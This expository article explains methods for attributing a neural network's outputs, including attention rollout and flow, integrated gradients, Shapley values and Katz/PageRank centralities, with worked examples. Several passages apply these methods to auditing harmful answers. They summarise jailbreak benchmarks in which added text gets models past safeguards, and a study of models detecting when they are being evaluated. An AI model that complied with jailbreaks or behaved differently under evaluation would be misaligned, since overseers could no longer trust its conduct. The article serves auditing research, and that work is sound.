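# Influence Measures for Attributing a Neural Network's Decisions: Rollout, Flow, Gradients and Centrality

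## Neural networks as layered graphs

Influence attribution scores each part of a neural network's input, or each component inside the network, by how much it contributed to a particular output. Engineers use it to debug models, and auditors can use it to investigate failures. For example, if a chatbot tells a user how to make a poison, an auditor may want to know which words of the conversation, or which components inside the model, led to that answer.

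A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Anyone with full access to the network can inspect every step, but there are too many to follow easily. Many attribution methods therefore simplify the arithmetic into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and score how much influence travels along the edges from input to output. Some of these methods come from work on language models (attention rollout and attention flow), some from calculus (gradient attributions), and some from network science (centralities, which score a node's importance from the graph alone). They all work on a layered graph, in which the nodes lie in ordered layers and edges run only from earlier layers to later ones. A path is a chain of edges from an input to an output.

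### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer with a causal mask as the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though it adds that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

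A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first turns each token in the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gaperon, the 32-layer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector holds 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms the vector at each position separately.

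Inside the attention part, several attention heads run in parallel. For a given position, a head computes a score for each position it can draw on and converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The head then transforms the vector at each of those positions, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the example "the key to the cabinets", after which the model must predict a singular or a plural verb. A head at the last position might give "key" a weight of 0.7 and spread the other 0.3 over the remaining tokens.

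In a model that generates text, the causal mask allows a token to attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (Lee, 2025) explains that the mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later position before the scores become shares, so those shares are exactly zero. Without the mask, a model in training could see the token it is supposed to predict. The first token therefore receives nothing from any other token, and only the last position, where the model predicts the next token, has access to the whole prompt.

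Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to that vector, and the route by which the old vector passes through unchanged is the residual connection. The final vector at a position is therefore a plain sum, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out:

final vector = starting vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

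The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. This gives each candidate next token a raw score, its logit, and the model then converts the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, so we can calculate how much each attention or MLP output added to the logit of "is". (Real models also rescale vectors, which analysts usually treat as a fixed multiplication.) But this calculation covers only each output's direct effect on the logit. What an MLP in layer 20 adds depends on everything the first 19 layers added, and we need the graph to trace that dependence back to the prompt.

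### Drawing the graph

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) represent a transformer as a graph with two nodes per token position in each layer, one after attention and one after the whole layer. The first node receives attention edges from every position up to and including its own, and a residual edge from its own position. Two edges connect the first node to the second, one for the MLP and one for the residual connection.

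Other papers draw the graph more coarsely or more finely. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses one node for each token position at each layer. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses two graphs for BERT, an older language model without a causal mask. The first has only the token vectors as nodes, and the second adds nodes for the attention heads and residual connections. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), the nodes are features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract with a separately trained dictionary, hoping each matches a recognisable concept.

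Even a coarse graph has far too many paths to list. With only one edge between any two positions that the causal mask lets connect from one layer to the next, a 32-layer model with a ten-token prompt has 273,438,880 paths from the first token to the final vector at the last position. Ferrando and Voita therefore prune the graph, working backwards from the final vector and keeping only edges whose importance exceeds a threshold (0.04 in one of their examples with the small model GPT-2).

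Such a graph can be exact for very simple transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) expands the equations for a model with one attention layer and no MLPs into a sum in which each term is one path. One path runs directly from the token to the logits, and the others each run through one head. A full model loses this exactness for two reasons. First, MLPs are not linear, so their effects do not split neatly into one term per path. Elhage and colleagues leave MLPs out of most of the paper and call that a major weakness. Second, the attention weights depend on the tokens. Ferrando and Voita treat the weights as constants for the one prediction under study, which is reasonable for describing that prediction. But changing a word in the prompt changes the edges as well as the inputs, so an auditor who asks whether the model would have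 answered the same way without a particular sentence is asking about a run that the graph does not describe.

### Choosing the edge weights

A graph's nodes and edges don't determine how strong each edge is, so someone has to choose the strengths before computing any measure of influence. This choice is easy to overlook because it is often part of the method.

Attention weights require the least extra computation, since the model already computes them. Abnar and Zuidema average them over the heads in each layer and give the residual connection half of the total weight, so that it also appears in the graph. These weights are never negative, and they don't reflect what the vectors contain. A head can give a token a weight of 0.9 and still add almost nothing if the token's transformed vector is close to zero. Lee describes research that found this pattern in early tokens, which receive high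 attention but contribute small vectors.

Lu and colleagues use local derivatives instead. A local derivative is the rate at which the receiving node changes when the sending node changes slightly, and it can be negative. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* multiplies this derivative by the sending node's activation, meaning its current value. The outgoing edges of a feature that is inactive on the prompt therefore have weight zero, however sensitive the next layer would be to that feature. Where the connection is linear, the derivative is the connection's coefficient, so the edge weight is the activation times that coefficient.

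Ferrando and Voita do without derivatives. Every node in their graph is a sum of incoming vectors, and an edge counts for more the closer its vector z lies to the sum s:

proximity(z, s) = the larger of 0 and ‖s‖ − ‖z − s‖

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total for the node gives importances that sum to 1.

The choice of edge weights can change which influences the graph shows. Lu and colleagues tested BERT on sentences where another noun comes between the subject and the verb, and the model must choose "is" or "are". With derivatives as weights, the subject pushed towards the correct verb and the intervening noun pushed against it. The strongest paths by attention weight did not distinguish the two nouns. Across all their tasks, residual connections made up 75.4% of the nodes on the derivative-based paths, but the attention-weight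 version did not include them as nodes. The models were small, with 6 and 12 layers, so the percentage may not hold for current ones. Attention weights cannot be negative in a model of any size, so they never show whether an influence supports or opposes an output.

### A worked network

A network small enough to check by hand shows what is at stake. It has three inputs, a, b and c, all equal to 1, three internal nodes and one output:

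- h1 = a + b
- h2 = a
- h3 = c
- y = 2·h1 − 2·h2 + h3

Substituting gives y = 2(a + b) − 2a + c = 2b + c, so y is 3 and does not depend on a. Setting b to 0 lowers y by 2, and setting c to 0 lowers it by 1. The true effects of a, b and c are therefore 0, 2 and 1, even though a has two paths to the output, through h1 and h2, while b and c have one each.

The weights of the seven edges depend on who is drawing:

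| Edge | Coefficient (local derivative) | Activation × coefficient | Share by size | Ferrando and Voita's importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → h1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b → h1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a → h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c → h3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 → y | 2 | 4 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| h2 → y | −2 | −2 | 2/5 | 0 |
| h3 → y | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

This network has no attention, so the "share by size" column stands in for attention weights. It drops the sign of each coefficient and divides by the total for the receiving node. Without the minus sign, h1 and h2 appear to contribute equally to y. Ferrando and Voita's rule removes the edge from h2 because −2 is so far from 3 that its proximity is zero. Only the columns that keep the sign show that the two routes from a oppose each other.

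Cancellation of this sort may also occur in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads erase what earlier layers have added by adding its negative. For instance, some neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights. They only suspect that this erasure happens, and they don't estimate how common it is.

The strength of a path is usually the product of its edge weights. With the coefficients as weights, the path from a through h1 has strength 1 × 2 = 2 and the path through h2 has strength 1 × (−2) = −2. (Attention flow is an exception, and takes the smallest weight on the path.)

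### Influence measures, axioms and ablation

An influence measure assigns each input or internal node a number for its influence on a chosen output. Many such measures are possible, and one way to choose among them is to set axioms, which are properties that every score from a measure must have. The analyst commits to these axioms before looking at any particular case.

A graph axiom requires a score of zero for any node with no path to the output, while a behavioural axiom requires it for any input that never affects the output. In the worked network, input a has two paths to the output but never affects it, so only the behavioural axiom requires its score to be zero. A measure could therefore satisfy the graph axiom on every graph and still assign a large score to a.

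Ablation tests what affects the output by removing or replacing part of an input or a model and measuring how the output changes. Abnar and Zuidema use a simple form called blank-out, which replaces each token in turn with an "unknown" token and records the change in the probability of the correct answer. Other researchers set a token's vector to zero or switch off a neuron. Something always has to replace the removed part, and the result depends on the replacement.

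A null input is one whose presence or absence never changes the output. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls it a dummy and uses a stricter definition, under which changing the input's value must never change the output, whatever values the other inputs take. A single ablation cannot show that an input meets this definition. For example, x(x − 1) equals 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so replacing a 1 with a 0 changes nothing, although other values of x do change the output. Input a in the worked network meets the definition because y = 2b + c for every value of a.

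### The Shapley value

Ablating inputs one at a time, known as leave-one-out, can also miss inputs that matter. Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, and either one alone is enough to produce a harmful answer. Removing just one doesn't prevent the harmful answer, so both get a score of zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, use a case like this to argue for the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

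Here the players are the two sentences, and a coalition is any subset of them. The payoff function v is 1 if the answer is harmful when only that coalition is present, and 0 if it is harmless. With neither sentence, v is 0; with either or both, it is 1. When the sentences are added one at a time, whichever comes first raises the payoff from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each sentence scores 1/2.

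With n players there are n! orders, and the Shapley value of player i is the average of what i adds on joining:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where P is the set of players who come before i in the order. In its usual modern form, four axioms characterise this value:

- Null player: if adding i to any coalition never changes the payoff, then φᵢ = 0.
- Symmetry: if i and j make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
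- Additivity: for two payoff functions v and w over the same players, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).
- Efficiency: the values of all the players sum to v(N), the payoff when everyone is present, with v set to 0 for the empty coalition.

In the example, symmetry and efficiency alone determine the answer, since two equal numbers that sum to 1 must each be 1/2. Leave-one-out violates efficiency because its two zeros do not sum to 1. Because of additivity, an auditor who wants to explain why one logit exceeded another can compute the Shapley values for each logit and subtract.

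The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. *A value for n-person games* (2009), a reissue of the 1953 paper in which Lloyd Shapley introduced the value, uses only three axioms, because one of them combines null player and efficiency. Uniqueness depends on efficiency, since doubling every Shapley value gives a different rule that still satisfies the other three axioms.

The amount of computation is a serious obstacle to an exact calculation, which needs the payoff of every coalition. A prompt of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 coalitions. In practice, people estimate the result by sampling random orders.

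The axioms also apply only to the payoff function v, which someone has to build from the model. If absent inputs take fixed values from a baseline, a reference input such as a blank prompt, then an input that the model ignores cannot change v, so it scores zero. But some versions of the method instead average the model's output over the cases in the data that match the inputs still present, and this can give an ignored input a nonzero score. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a model that computes y² and ignores its other input, x. In their data, x and y are both 5 in one very rare case. In all other cases x is 1, and y is 1 or 2 equally often. To explain the rare case, the method starts from the average output with neither input known, about 2.5. Knowing that x is 5 identifies the rare case and raises the expected output to 25, just as knowing that y is 5 would. The two inputs therefore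 split the difference of 22.5 equally, and x scores 11.25.

The null player axiom holds throughout because x is not a null player in that v, even though it is a null input of the model. The problem also occurred in a linear model that Sundararajan and Najmi trained to predict the progression of diabetes from ten variables, seven of which the model did not use. Averaging over the data gave those seven nonzero scores, while the fixed baseline gave them zero.

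## Stating which decision is to be explained

To build a payoff function from a model, an auditor has to turn a question such as "why did it answer that?" into a computable number. This requires choosing a target (the number to explain), units (the parts that receive scores) and a baseline (what replaces a part when it is removed). Changing any of these choices can reorder the scores, so readers need to know all three to interpret an attribution.

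Outside auditors will soon do more of this work. On 4 December 2026, Reuters reported that the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) gives an example of a fully stated design. It investigates which words lead Phi-3 models to classify a text as a test rather than real use. The quantity to be explained is the logit of "Evaluation" minus the logit of "Deployment" at the last position. The paper attributes this difference to the tokens of the text, excluding the surrounding instructions, and uses a baseline that sets every token's vector to zero.

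### The target

The simplest target is one token's logit, but a logit alone doesn't determine what the model does. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A difference between two logits is safer because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

logit(Okay) − logit(Sorry) = log( p(Okay) / p(Sorry) )

Suppose that three words of a prompt have the following effects (the numbers are invented):

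| Word | Effect on logit of "Okay" | Effect on logit of "Sorry" | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| detailed | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| bomb | +1 | +4 | −3 |

When the target is the logit of "Okay", "Write" has the most influence and "bomb" pushes slightly towards complying. When the target is the difference instead, "Write" has no influence and "bomb" has the most, pushing towards refusing.

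Even different versions of one token's score can give different rankings. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, attributed a token's logit, log-probability and probability in turn, using integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between the baseline and the input. Across 120 factual questions, the rank correlation between the orderings of prompt tokens was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Log-probability and probability gave different orderings even though they always rise and fall together. At any single point their gradients rank the inputs identically, because one is the other multiplied by the probability. But the probability changes between baseline and input, so the two averages weight the points differently.

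An auditor usually cares about a whole answer, and a single token is only a proxy for it. In ordinary chat models the proxy can be reasonable. *SDialog* (2025) found that "I", the usual first word of a refusal, had a probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" as its refusal score in a small Llama model. About 88% of the refusals in its data begin that way. Yet if we pick one refused and one answered prompt at random from a balanced sample, the refused one has the higher score only about 76% of the time.

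The probability of the whole answer avoids relying on its opening. Its logarithm is a sum over the answer's tokens:

log p(answer | prompt) = the sum over t of log p(token t | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

*DeltaTrace* (2026) uses this target for a stored answer. It masks parts of the prompt, keeps the answer's tokens fixed and measures how far their log-probability falls. This target depends on exact wording, so if an edited prompt led the model to give the same dangerous instructions in other words, the stored answer could become much less likely with no gain in safety.

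Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, have the model write a new answer and measure how close its meaning is to a chosen text. That text can be the original answer, a reference answer or a description of one aspect, such as a sentiment. This target needs only the model's text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) offers log-probability as a target for auditors who can see the logits and similarity for those who can't.

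### Why reasoning models begin with "Okay"

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so their first word does not indicate their decision. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and sampled their responses. The vast majority began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused.

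To find out why, Yang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the prompt tokens. For the reasoning model the target was logit("Okay") − logit("Sorry"). For an ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family, they reversed it. They then picked out structural tokens, such as "Write" or a line break, and harmful tokens, such as "bomb", and computed two metrics:

- Peak structural dominance: the highest score of any structural token divided by the highest score of any harmful token.
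- First harmful rank: the position of the first harmful token when all tokens are listed from the highest score to the lowest.

They averaged both over the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, split by whether the reasoning model eventually refused:

| Model | Requests | Peak structural dominance | First harmful rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Reasoning model refused | 1.87 | 5.32 |
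| Reasoning | Reasoning model refused | 3.28 | 4.38 |
| Instruction-tuned | Reasoning model gave harmful output | 2.19 | 5.63 |
| Reasoning | Reasoning model gave harmful output | 3.50 | 3.72 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning model detects the harmful words earlier than the instruction-tuned model does, but that the instruction to produce something outweighs them.

The reversed targets make this comparison hard to interpret, because reversing a target flips the sign of every score. Suppose two structural tokens score 4 and −1, and two harmful tokens score 2 and −3. The structural dominance is 4/2 = 2, and the first harmful token ranks second. Under the reversed target the scores become −4, 1, −2 and 3, so the dominance is 1/3 and a harmful token ranks first. If the metrics use signed scores, the same model can produce either pair of results. A high rank for "bomb" in the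 reasoning model would then mean that the word pushed towards "Okay", which would be little evidence that the model had detected the danger. Using absolute values would remove this problem but hide which way each word pushed.

The comparison within the reasoning model doesn't have this flaw. Average dominance there is 3.28 for eventual refusals and 3.50 for harmful outputs. Yang and colleagues report no spread for these averages, and a gap this small is weak evidence about why some requests ended in harm. The target is also poorly suited to that question, because responses in both groups tend to begin with "Okay".

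The opening affects the outcome. When Yang and colleagues forced the 8-billion-parameter model to begin with "Safety", the success rate of harmful requests on another benchmark fell from 37.38% to 4.47%, and in the smaller model from 49.20% to 20.13%. But to explain a particular harmful answer, an auditor would need a target that differs between refusing and complying, such as the log-probability of the answer.

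### Attributing a model or attributing a judge

Another possible target is a harm score from a judge, usually a second language model that reads the output. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) attribute such a score in *JailNewsBench*, a benchmark of requests for fake news. Their judge function takes the prompt and the finished article. They apply integrated gradients to the judge's input, suggest a zero vector as the baseline, and convert the sizes of the attribution scores into shares. They add up the five largest token shares in each of three parts of the prompt: the original instruction, the jailbreak text added to get past the model's safeguards, and the source news article.

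For the three closed models that wrote articles (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4), the jailbreak text received 0.22 to 0.31 of the total and the original instruction received 0.36 to 0.43. For six open models, the jailbreak text received 0.37 to 0.48 and the original instruction received 0.17 to 0.30. Kaneko and colleagues found that models with larger jailbreak shares tended to comply more often, while those with larger instruction shares tended to produce more harmful articles. They infer that the jailbreak text gets the model to comply and the original instruction determines how harmful the result is.

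The design can't separate those effects from the judge's own reading. Suppose a judge adds 1 point when the prompt contains a jailbreak phrase and 2 points when the answer is harmful, and the model would have given the same harmful answer without the phrase. Attributing the judge's score gives the phrase 1 point, although it had no effect on the model's answer. The model's behaviour does enter the calculation, because the judge reads a different article from each model, but the calculation treats that article as fixed and so doesn't measure how a different prompt would have changed it. The benchmark's judges are also closed models, and Kaneko and colleagues don't explain whose gradients they used.

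Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, avoid the problem by showing the classifier only the output. They mask part of the prompt, have the model write new answers and classify those. Masking a word can then change the score only by changing what the model writes, although the classifier's mistakes can still affect the score. In one example, they asked GPT-2 for "a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and the average sentiment was negative. Without "horrible", the average rose above zero, but many stories were still negative. So "horrible" explains the negative average, but an auditor who wanted very negative stories to be rare might need a different explanation or find none.

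*SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a survey of causal methods for language-model security, defines a token's effect as 1 if replacing the token flips the judge's verdict and 0 otherwise. With random sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers, so a single flip might have happened without the replacement. Measuring the effect therefore requires repeated runs.

### The units

The words a model generates become inputs for the words that follow, so the auditor has to decide whether to score them. In Nguyen's experiment, the words the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the user's question, 10% for the system prompt and 36% for formatting tokens. The question also influenced those generated words, so its lower share doesn't mean that it hardly mattered. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking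 of the prompt tokens also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two versions.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* computes scores for its surrounding instructions and then discards those scores, which differs from holding the instructions fixed. For example, if a model computes w × x and both inputs equal 1, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each input a score of 1/2. Discarding the score of w leaves x with 1/2, but holding w at 1 gives x a score of 1.

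Shapley values also depend on the size of the units. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request and two sentences that each claim the user is a chemist, and the model complies if and only if the request and at least one claim are present. With three units, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the request and 1/6 for each claim. If the auditor treats the two claims as a single unit, the request and the claims get 1/2 each, so the claims' joint share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 with no change to the model. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores a sentence by adding up its tokens' values, and this sum can differ from the value the sentence would get as one unit.

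In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score larger units, such as retrieved passages, instruction blocks and turns of dialogue, by the information each adds once the rest is known. They open with an example in which two people give the same directions to a café, and argue that the first person should get most of the credit. But their formula gives exact duplicates a score of zero each. An auditor who finds repeated passages can score them as a group.

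Units inside the model suit a different purpose. In a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues scored the connections between attention heads and other components, then summed the positive scores on each head's outgoing connections. They selected 200 heads in each of two instruction-tuned models as candidates for producing refusals. Such a list could help a developer decide where to intervene, but it wouldn't show an auditor which document in the prompt led to a harmful answer.

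### The baseline

Vectors of zeros are a common baseline, but they match no real token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that models which generate text from left to right never learn to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. The model in that paper learns by filling in masked tokens, so its mask vector does represent a missing word. A zero baseline can distort results, as in an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) where integrated gradients gave too much credit to early tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the prediction.

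Replacing words in the text keeps the input closer to what the model was trained on. Goethals and colleagues replace words with underscores, which mark that something is missing. Amara and colleagues compare deletion with substituting neutral words or antonyms, since deletion often breaks the grammar. An antonym tests the effect of the opposite meaning, while a neutral word tests the effect of losing the meaning. Because harmless rewording also changes a model's output, *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of any edit with those of a reference set of harmless edits, such as paraphrases.

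For their attention-head analysis, Yang and colleagues used a harmless version of each prompt as the baseline. For example, they paired a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with one for a tutorial on building a model. This isolates what differs between the two prompts, because integrated gradients multiplies each input's average gradient by its difference from the baseline. Any token that is the same in both prompts, such as "Write", therefore scores exactly zero.

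Yang and colleagues don't state which baseline they used in their study of "Okay". If they had used harmless twins there too, "Write" and the line breaks would all have scored zero, so structural words could not have dominated wherever a harmful word had a positive score. Their finding that structural words dominate therefore depends on a baseline in which those words are absent.

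## What the axioms of network centrality guarantee

After fixing the target, units and baseline, an auditor still needs a rule for turning a graph's edge weights into scores. Network scientists have compared many such rules, mostly for social networks and the web, and have identified sets of axioms that only one rule satisfies. *An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities* (Wąs and Skibski, 2021) gives such sets for four well-known measures. The axioms are about graphs, so an auditor has to check whether each one fits what a neural network does.

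### Four feedback centralities

A feedback centrality scores a node by the scores of the nodes that point to it. The formulas need four quantities:

- w(u, v) is the weight of the edge from u to v, which must be positive.
- D(u) is the total weight of u's outgoing edges.
- s(v) is v's starting importance, which the analyst sets at zero or more.
- α is a decay factor that shrinks importance at every step.

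Each sum below runs over the nodes u that have an edge to v:

| Centrality | Score of node v |
|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | F(v) = (1/λ) × sum of w(u, v) · F(u) |
| Katz centrality | F(v) = s(v) + α × sum of w(u, v) · F(u) |
| Katz prestige | F(v) = sum of [w(u, v) / D(u)] · F(u) |
| PageRank | F(v) = s(v) + α × sum of [w(u, v) / D(u)] · F(u) |

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of edge weights. It is roughly the factor by which total importance would grow per step if nodes kept copying their importance along their edges.

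Wąs and Skibski explain the differences by imagining something that spreads through the network, such as money or a virus. Each node v starts with the amount s(v). At every step, the amount shrinks to α times its size and moves along the outgoing edges. A virus is copied in full along every edge and multiplied by the edge's weight. Money is split among the edges, so the edge from u to v carries the share w(u, v) / D(u).

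Katz centrality is the total amount that ever reaches a node under copying, and PageRank is the total under splitting. These totals are finite when α is below 1/λ for Katz and below 1 for PageRank. When α equals these limits, the totals diverge, but the average amount at a node over time converges to eigenvector centrality for copying and Katz prestige for splitting.

PageRank began as a way to rank web pages. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Wąs and Skibski, 2020) describes a surfer who follows a random link with probability α and otherwise stops. A page's PageRank is proportional to the expected number of times the surfer visits it.

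### The seven axioms

Each axiom in the 2021 paper describes either a change to a graph G that should leave most scores alone, or a graph so simple that the right scores are obvious. All four centralities satisfy the first three:

- Locality: adding a separate graph G′ that shares no nodes with G leaves the scores in G unchanged. F_v(G + G′) = F_v(G) for every v in G.
- Edge Deletion: deleting an edge that starts at u affects only nodes that u can reach. F_v(G without the edge) = F_v(G) for every other v.
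- Node Combination: suppose that u, t and every node reachable from them have the same total outgoing weight D. Multiply u's outgoing weights by F_u / (F_u + F_t) and t's by F_t / (F_u + F_t), then merge the two nodes. The merged node scores F_u + F_t, and all other scores stay the same.

Two more axioms concern changes to a single node u, for any number x greater than 0:

- Edge Multiplication: multiplying all of u's outgoing weights by x changes no score. F_v(G′) = F_v(G) for every v.
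- Edge Compensation: divide s(u) and u's incoming weights by x, and multiply its outgoing weights by x. Then F_u(G′) = F_u(G) / x, and F_v(G′) = F_v(G) for every other v. (An edge from u to itself keeps its weight.)

The last two fix the scores in simple graphs:

- Isolated-node axiom: a node with no edges keeps its starting importance, so F_v(G) = s(v). Wąs and Skibski call this axiom Baseline, but it has nothing to do with a baseline input.
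- Cycle: in a ring of n nodes whose edges all have the same weight, every node gets the average starting importance. F_v(G) = (sum of all s(u)) / n.

Wąs and Skibski prove that five axioms are enough to single out each centrality, up to the choice of α for Katz and PageRank:

| Centrality | Shared axioms | Change to one node | Simple graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | Locality, Edge Deletion, Node Combination | Edge Compensation | Cycle |
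| Katz centrality | Locality, Edge Deletion, Node Combination | Edge Compensation | Isolated-node |
| Katz prestige | Locality, Edge Deletion, Node Combination | Edge Multiplication | Cycle |
| PageRank | Locality, Edge Deletion, Node Combination | Edge Multiplication | Isolated-node |

The proof for Katz and PageRank derives how much a single edge adds to the score of the node at its end. It starts with two nodes joined by an edge of weight 1, where the first node has importance r and the second has none of its own. The shared axioms and the isolated-node axiom imply that the second node's score is α·r, for some constant α. If the edge's weight changes to q, the score stays at α·r under Edge Multiplication but becomes α·r·q under Edge Compensation. Merging two such pairs with Node Combination extends the result to a node with several outgoing edges. If their total weight is D, an edge of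 weight q adds α·r·q/D in PageRank and α·r·q in Katz centrality. Adding up the contributions from a node's incoming edges gives the formulas in the first table.

### What survives in a layered network

Two of the four measures, eigenvector centrality and Katz prestige, cannot be used on layered networks because these contain no cycles. Wąs and Skibski define both measures only for graphs made up of strongly connected pieces, within which every node can reach every other. In a layered network, all eigenvalues of the weight matrix are zero, so the factor 1/λ in eigenvector centrality is undefined. Katz prestige gives every node a score of zero, because the inputs have no incoming edges and pass on nothing. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, point out the same weakness in Seeley's index, another name for Katz prestige. Only groups of nodes that a walk can enter but never leave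 keep a nonzero score, and a single dead end does not count as such a group.

Katz centrality and PageRank do work. No walk can have more edges than the longest path, so their sums are finite even without decay, at α = 1. Setting α = 1 is also the natural choice, because a neural network does not weaken a signal just because it passes through more layers. With α = 1/2, a path of ten edges would count for less than a thousandth of its strength.

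To measure how much an input influences the output y, we can set that input's starting importance to 1 and every other node's to 0, then read off F(y). At α = 1, Katz centrality then gives the total strength of the paths from the input to y. With PageRank, every input scores 1 if y is the only dead end, because everything that leaves an input eventually arrives at y. To tell the inputs apart, we have to run PageRank backwards, starting with an importance of 1 at y and splitting each node's importance among the nodes with edges into it. The direction makes no difference to Katz centrality, since a path's strength is the same product either way.

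The worked network from earlier, with h1 = a + b, h2 = a, h3 = c and y = 2·h1 − 2·h2 + h3, shows the difference. All its edge weights must be positive, so the minus sign has to go:

| Measure (α = 1, signs removed) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz centrality | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| PageRank, input to output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PageRank, output to input | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| True effect of setting the input to 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

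Katz centrality and backward PageRank both rank a first, and no axiom in the system prevents this. Edge Deletion and Locality together imply the graph axiom, that an input with no path to y adds nothing to y's score, but not the behavioural axiom. The graph axiom follows because deleting such an input's edges would isolate it without changing F(y).

The choice between Katz and PageRank matters less for attention weights, because they sum to 1 at each receiving position. When we run the measures backwards through the network, D is therefore 1 at every receiving position, and the two measures agree. Attention rollout can be interpreted as a random walk for the same reason.

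### Whether uniqueness holds without cycles

An auditor cannot justify using Katz centrality for layered networks by arguing that it is the only measure with the five properties listed for it. If the axioms apply only to acyclic graphs, each one covers fewer cases, so other measures may also satisfy all five. Wąs and Skibski do not discuss this restriction, but their definitions are enough to settle the matter.

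The problem is the Node Combination axiom, which applies only when two nodes and everything reachable from them have the same total outgoing weight. In a finite acyclic graph, every route ends at a node with no outgoing edges, whose total is 0. The shared total must therefore be 0, so the axiom applies only to pairs of nodes with no outgoing edges.

Now consider a measure that adds up path strengths but multiplies each by a factor g(k) that depends on the number of edges k:

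F(v) = sum over k of g(k) × (total strength of the k-edge paths ending at v)

Each path also counts in proportion to the starting importance of its first node. Set g(0) to 1 and let the other factors be any non-negative numbers. Katz centrality is the special case g(k) = αᵏ, but every other choice satisfies the same five axioms on acyclic graphs:

- Locality and Edge Deletion hold because F(v) depends only on paths that end at v.
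- Edge Compensation holds because the factors x and 1/x cancel along any path through the altered node.
- Merging two dead ends simply pools the paths that arrive at them, as Node Combination requires.
- An isolated node has only the path of zero edges, so its score is s(v).

We could even set g(1) to 1 and ignore all longer paths. That measure would satisfy every axiom and give all three inputs of the worked network a score of zero. The same argument applies to PageRank if we replace each edge weight with its share.

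The six axioms in the 2020 paper on PageRank avoid this problem. One of them, Edge Swap, lets two nodes with equal scores and equally many outgoing edges exchange the ends of two edges without changing any score. Suppose that u gets its score r through a one-edge path, while t starts with importance r. If each has a single outgoing edge, u's edge delivers r·g(2)/g(1) and t's delivers r·g(1). Swapping the ends leaves the scores unchanged only if these amounts are equal, so g(2) must be g(1)². The same argument for longer paths leaves only g(k) = αᵏ.

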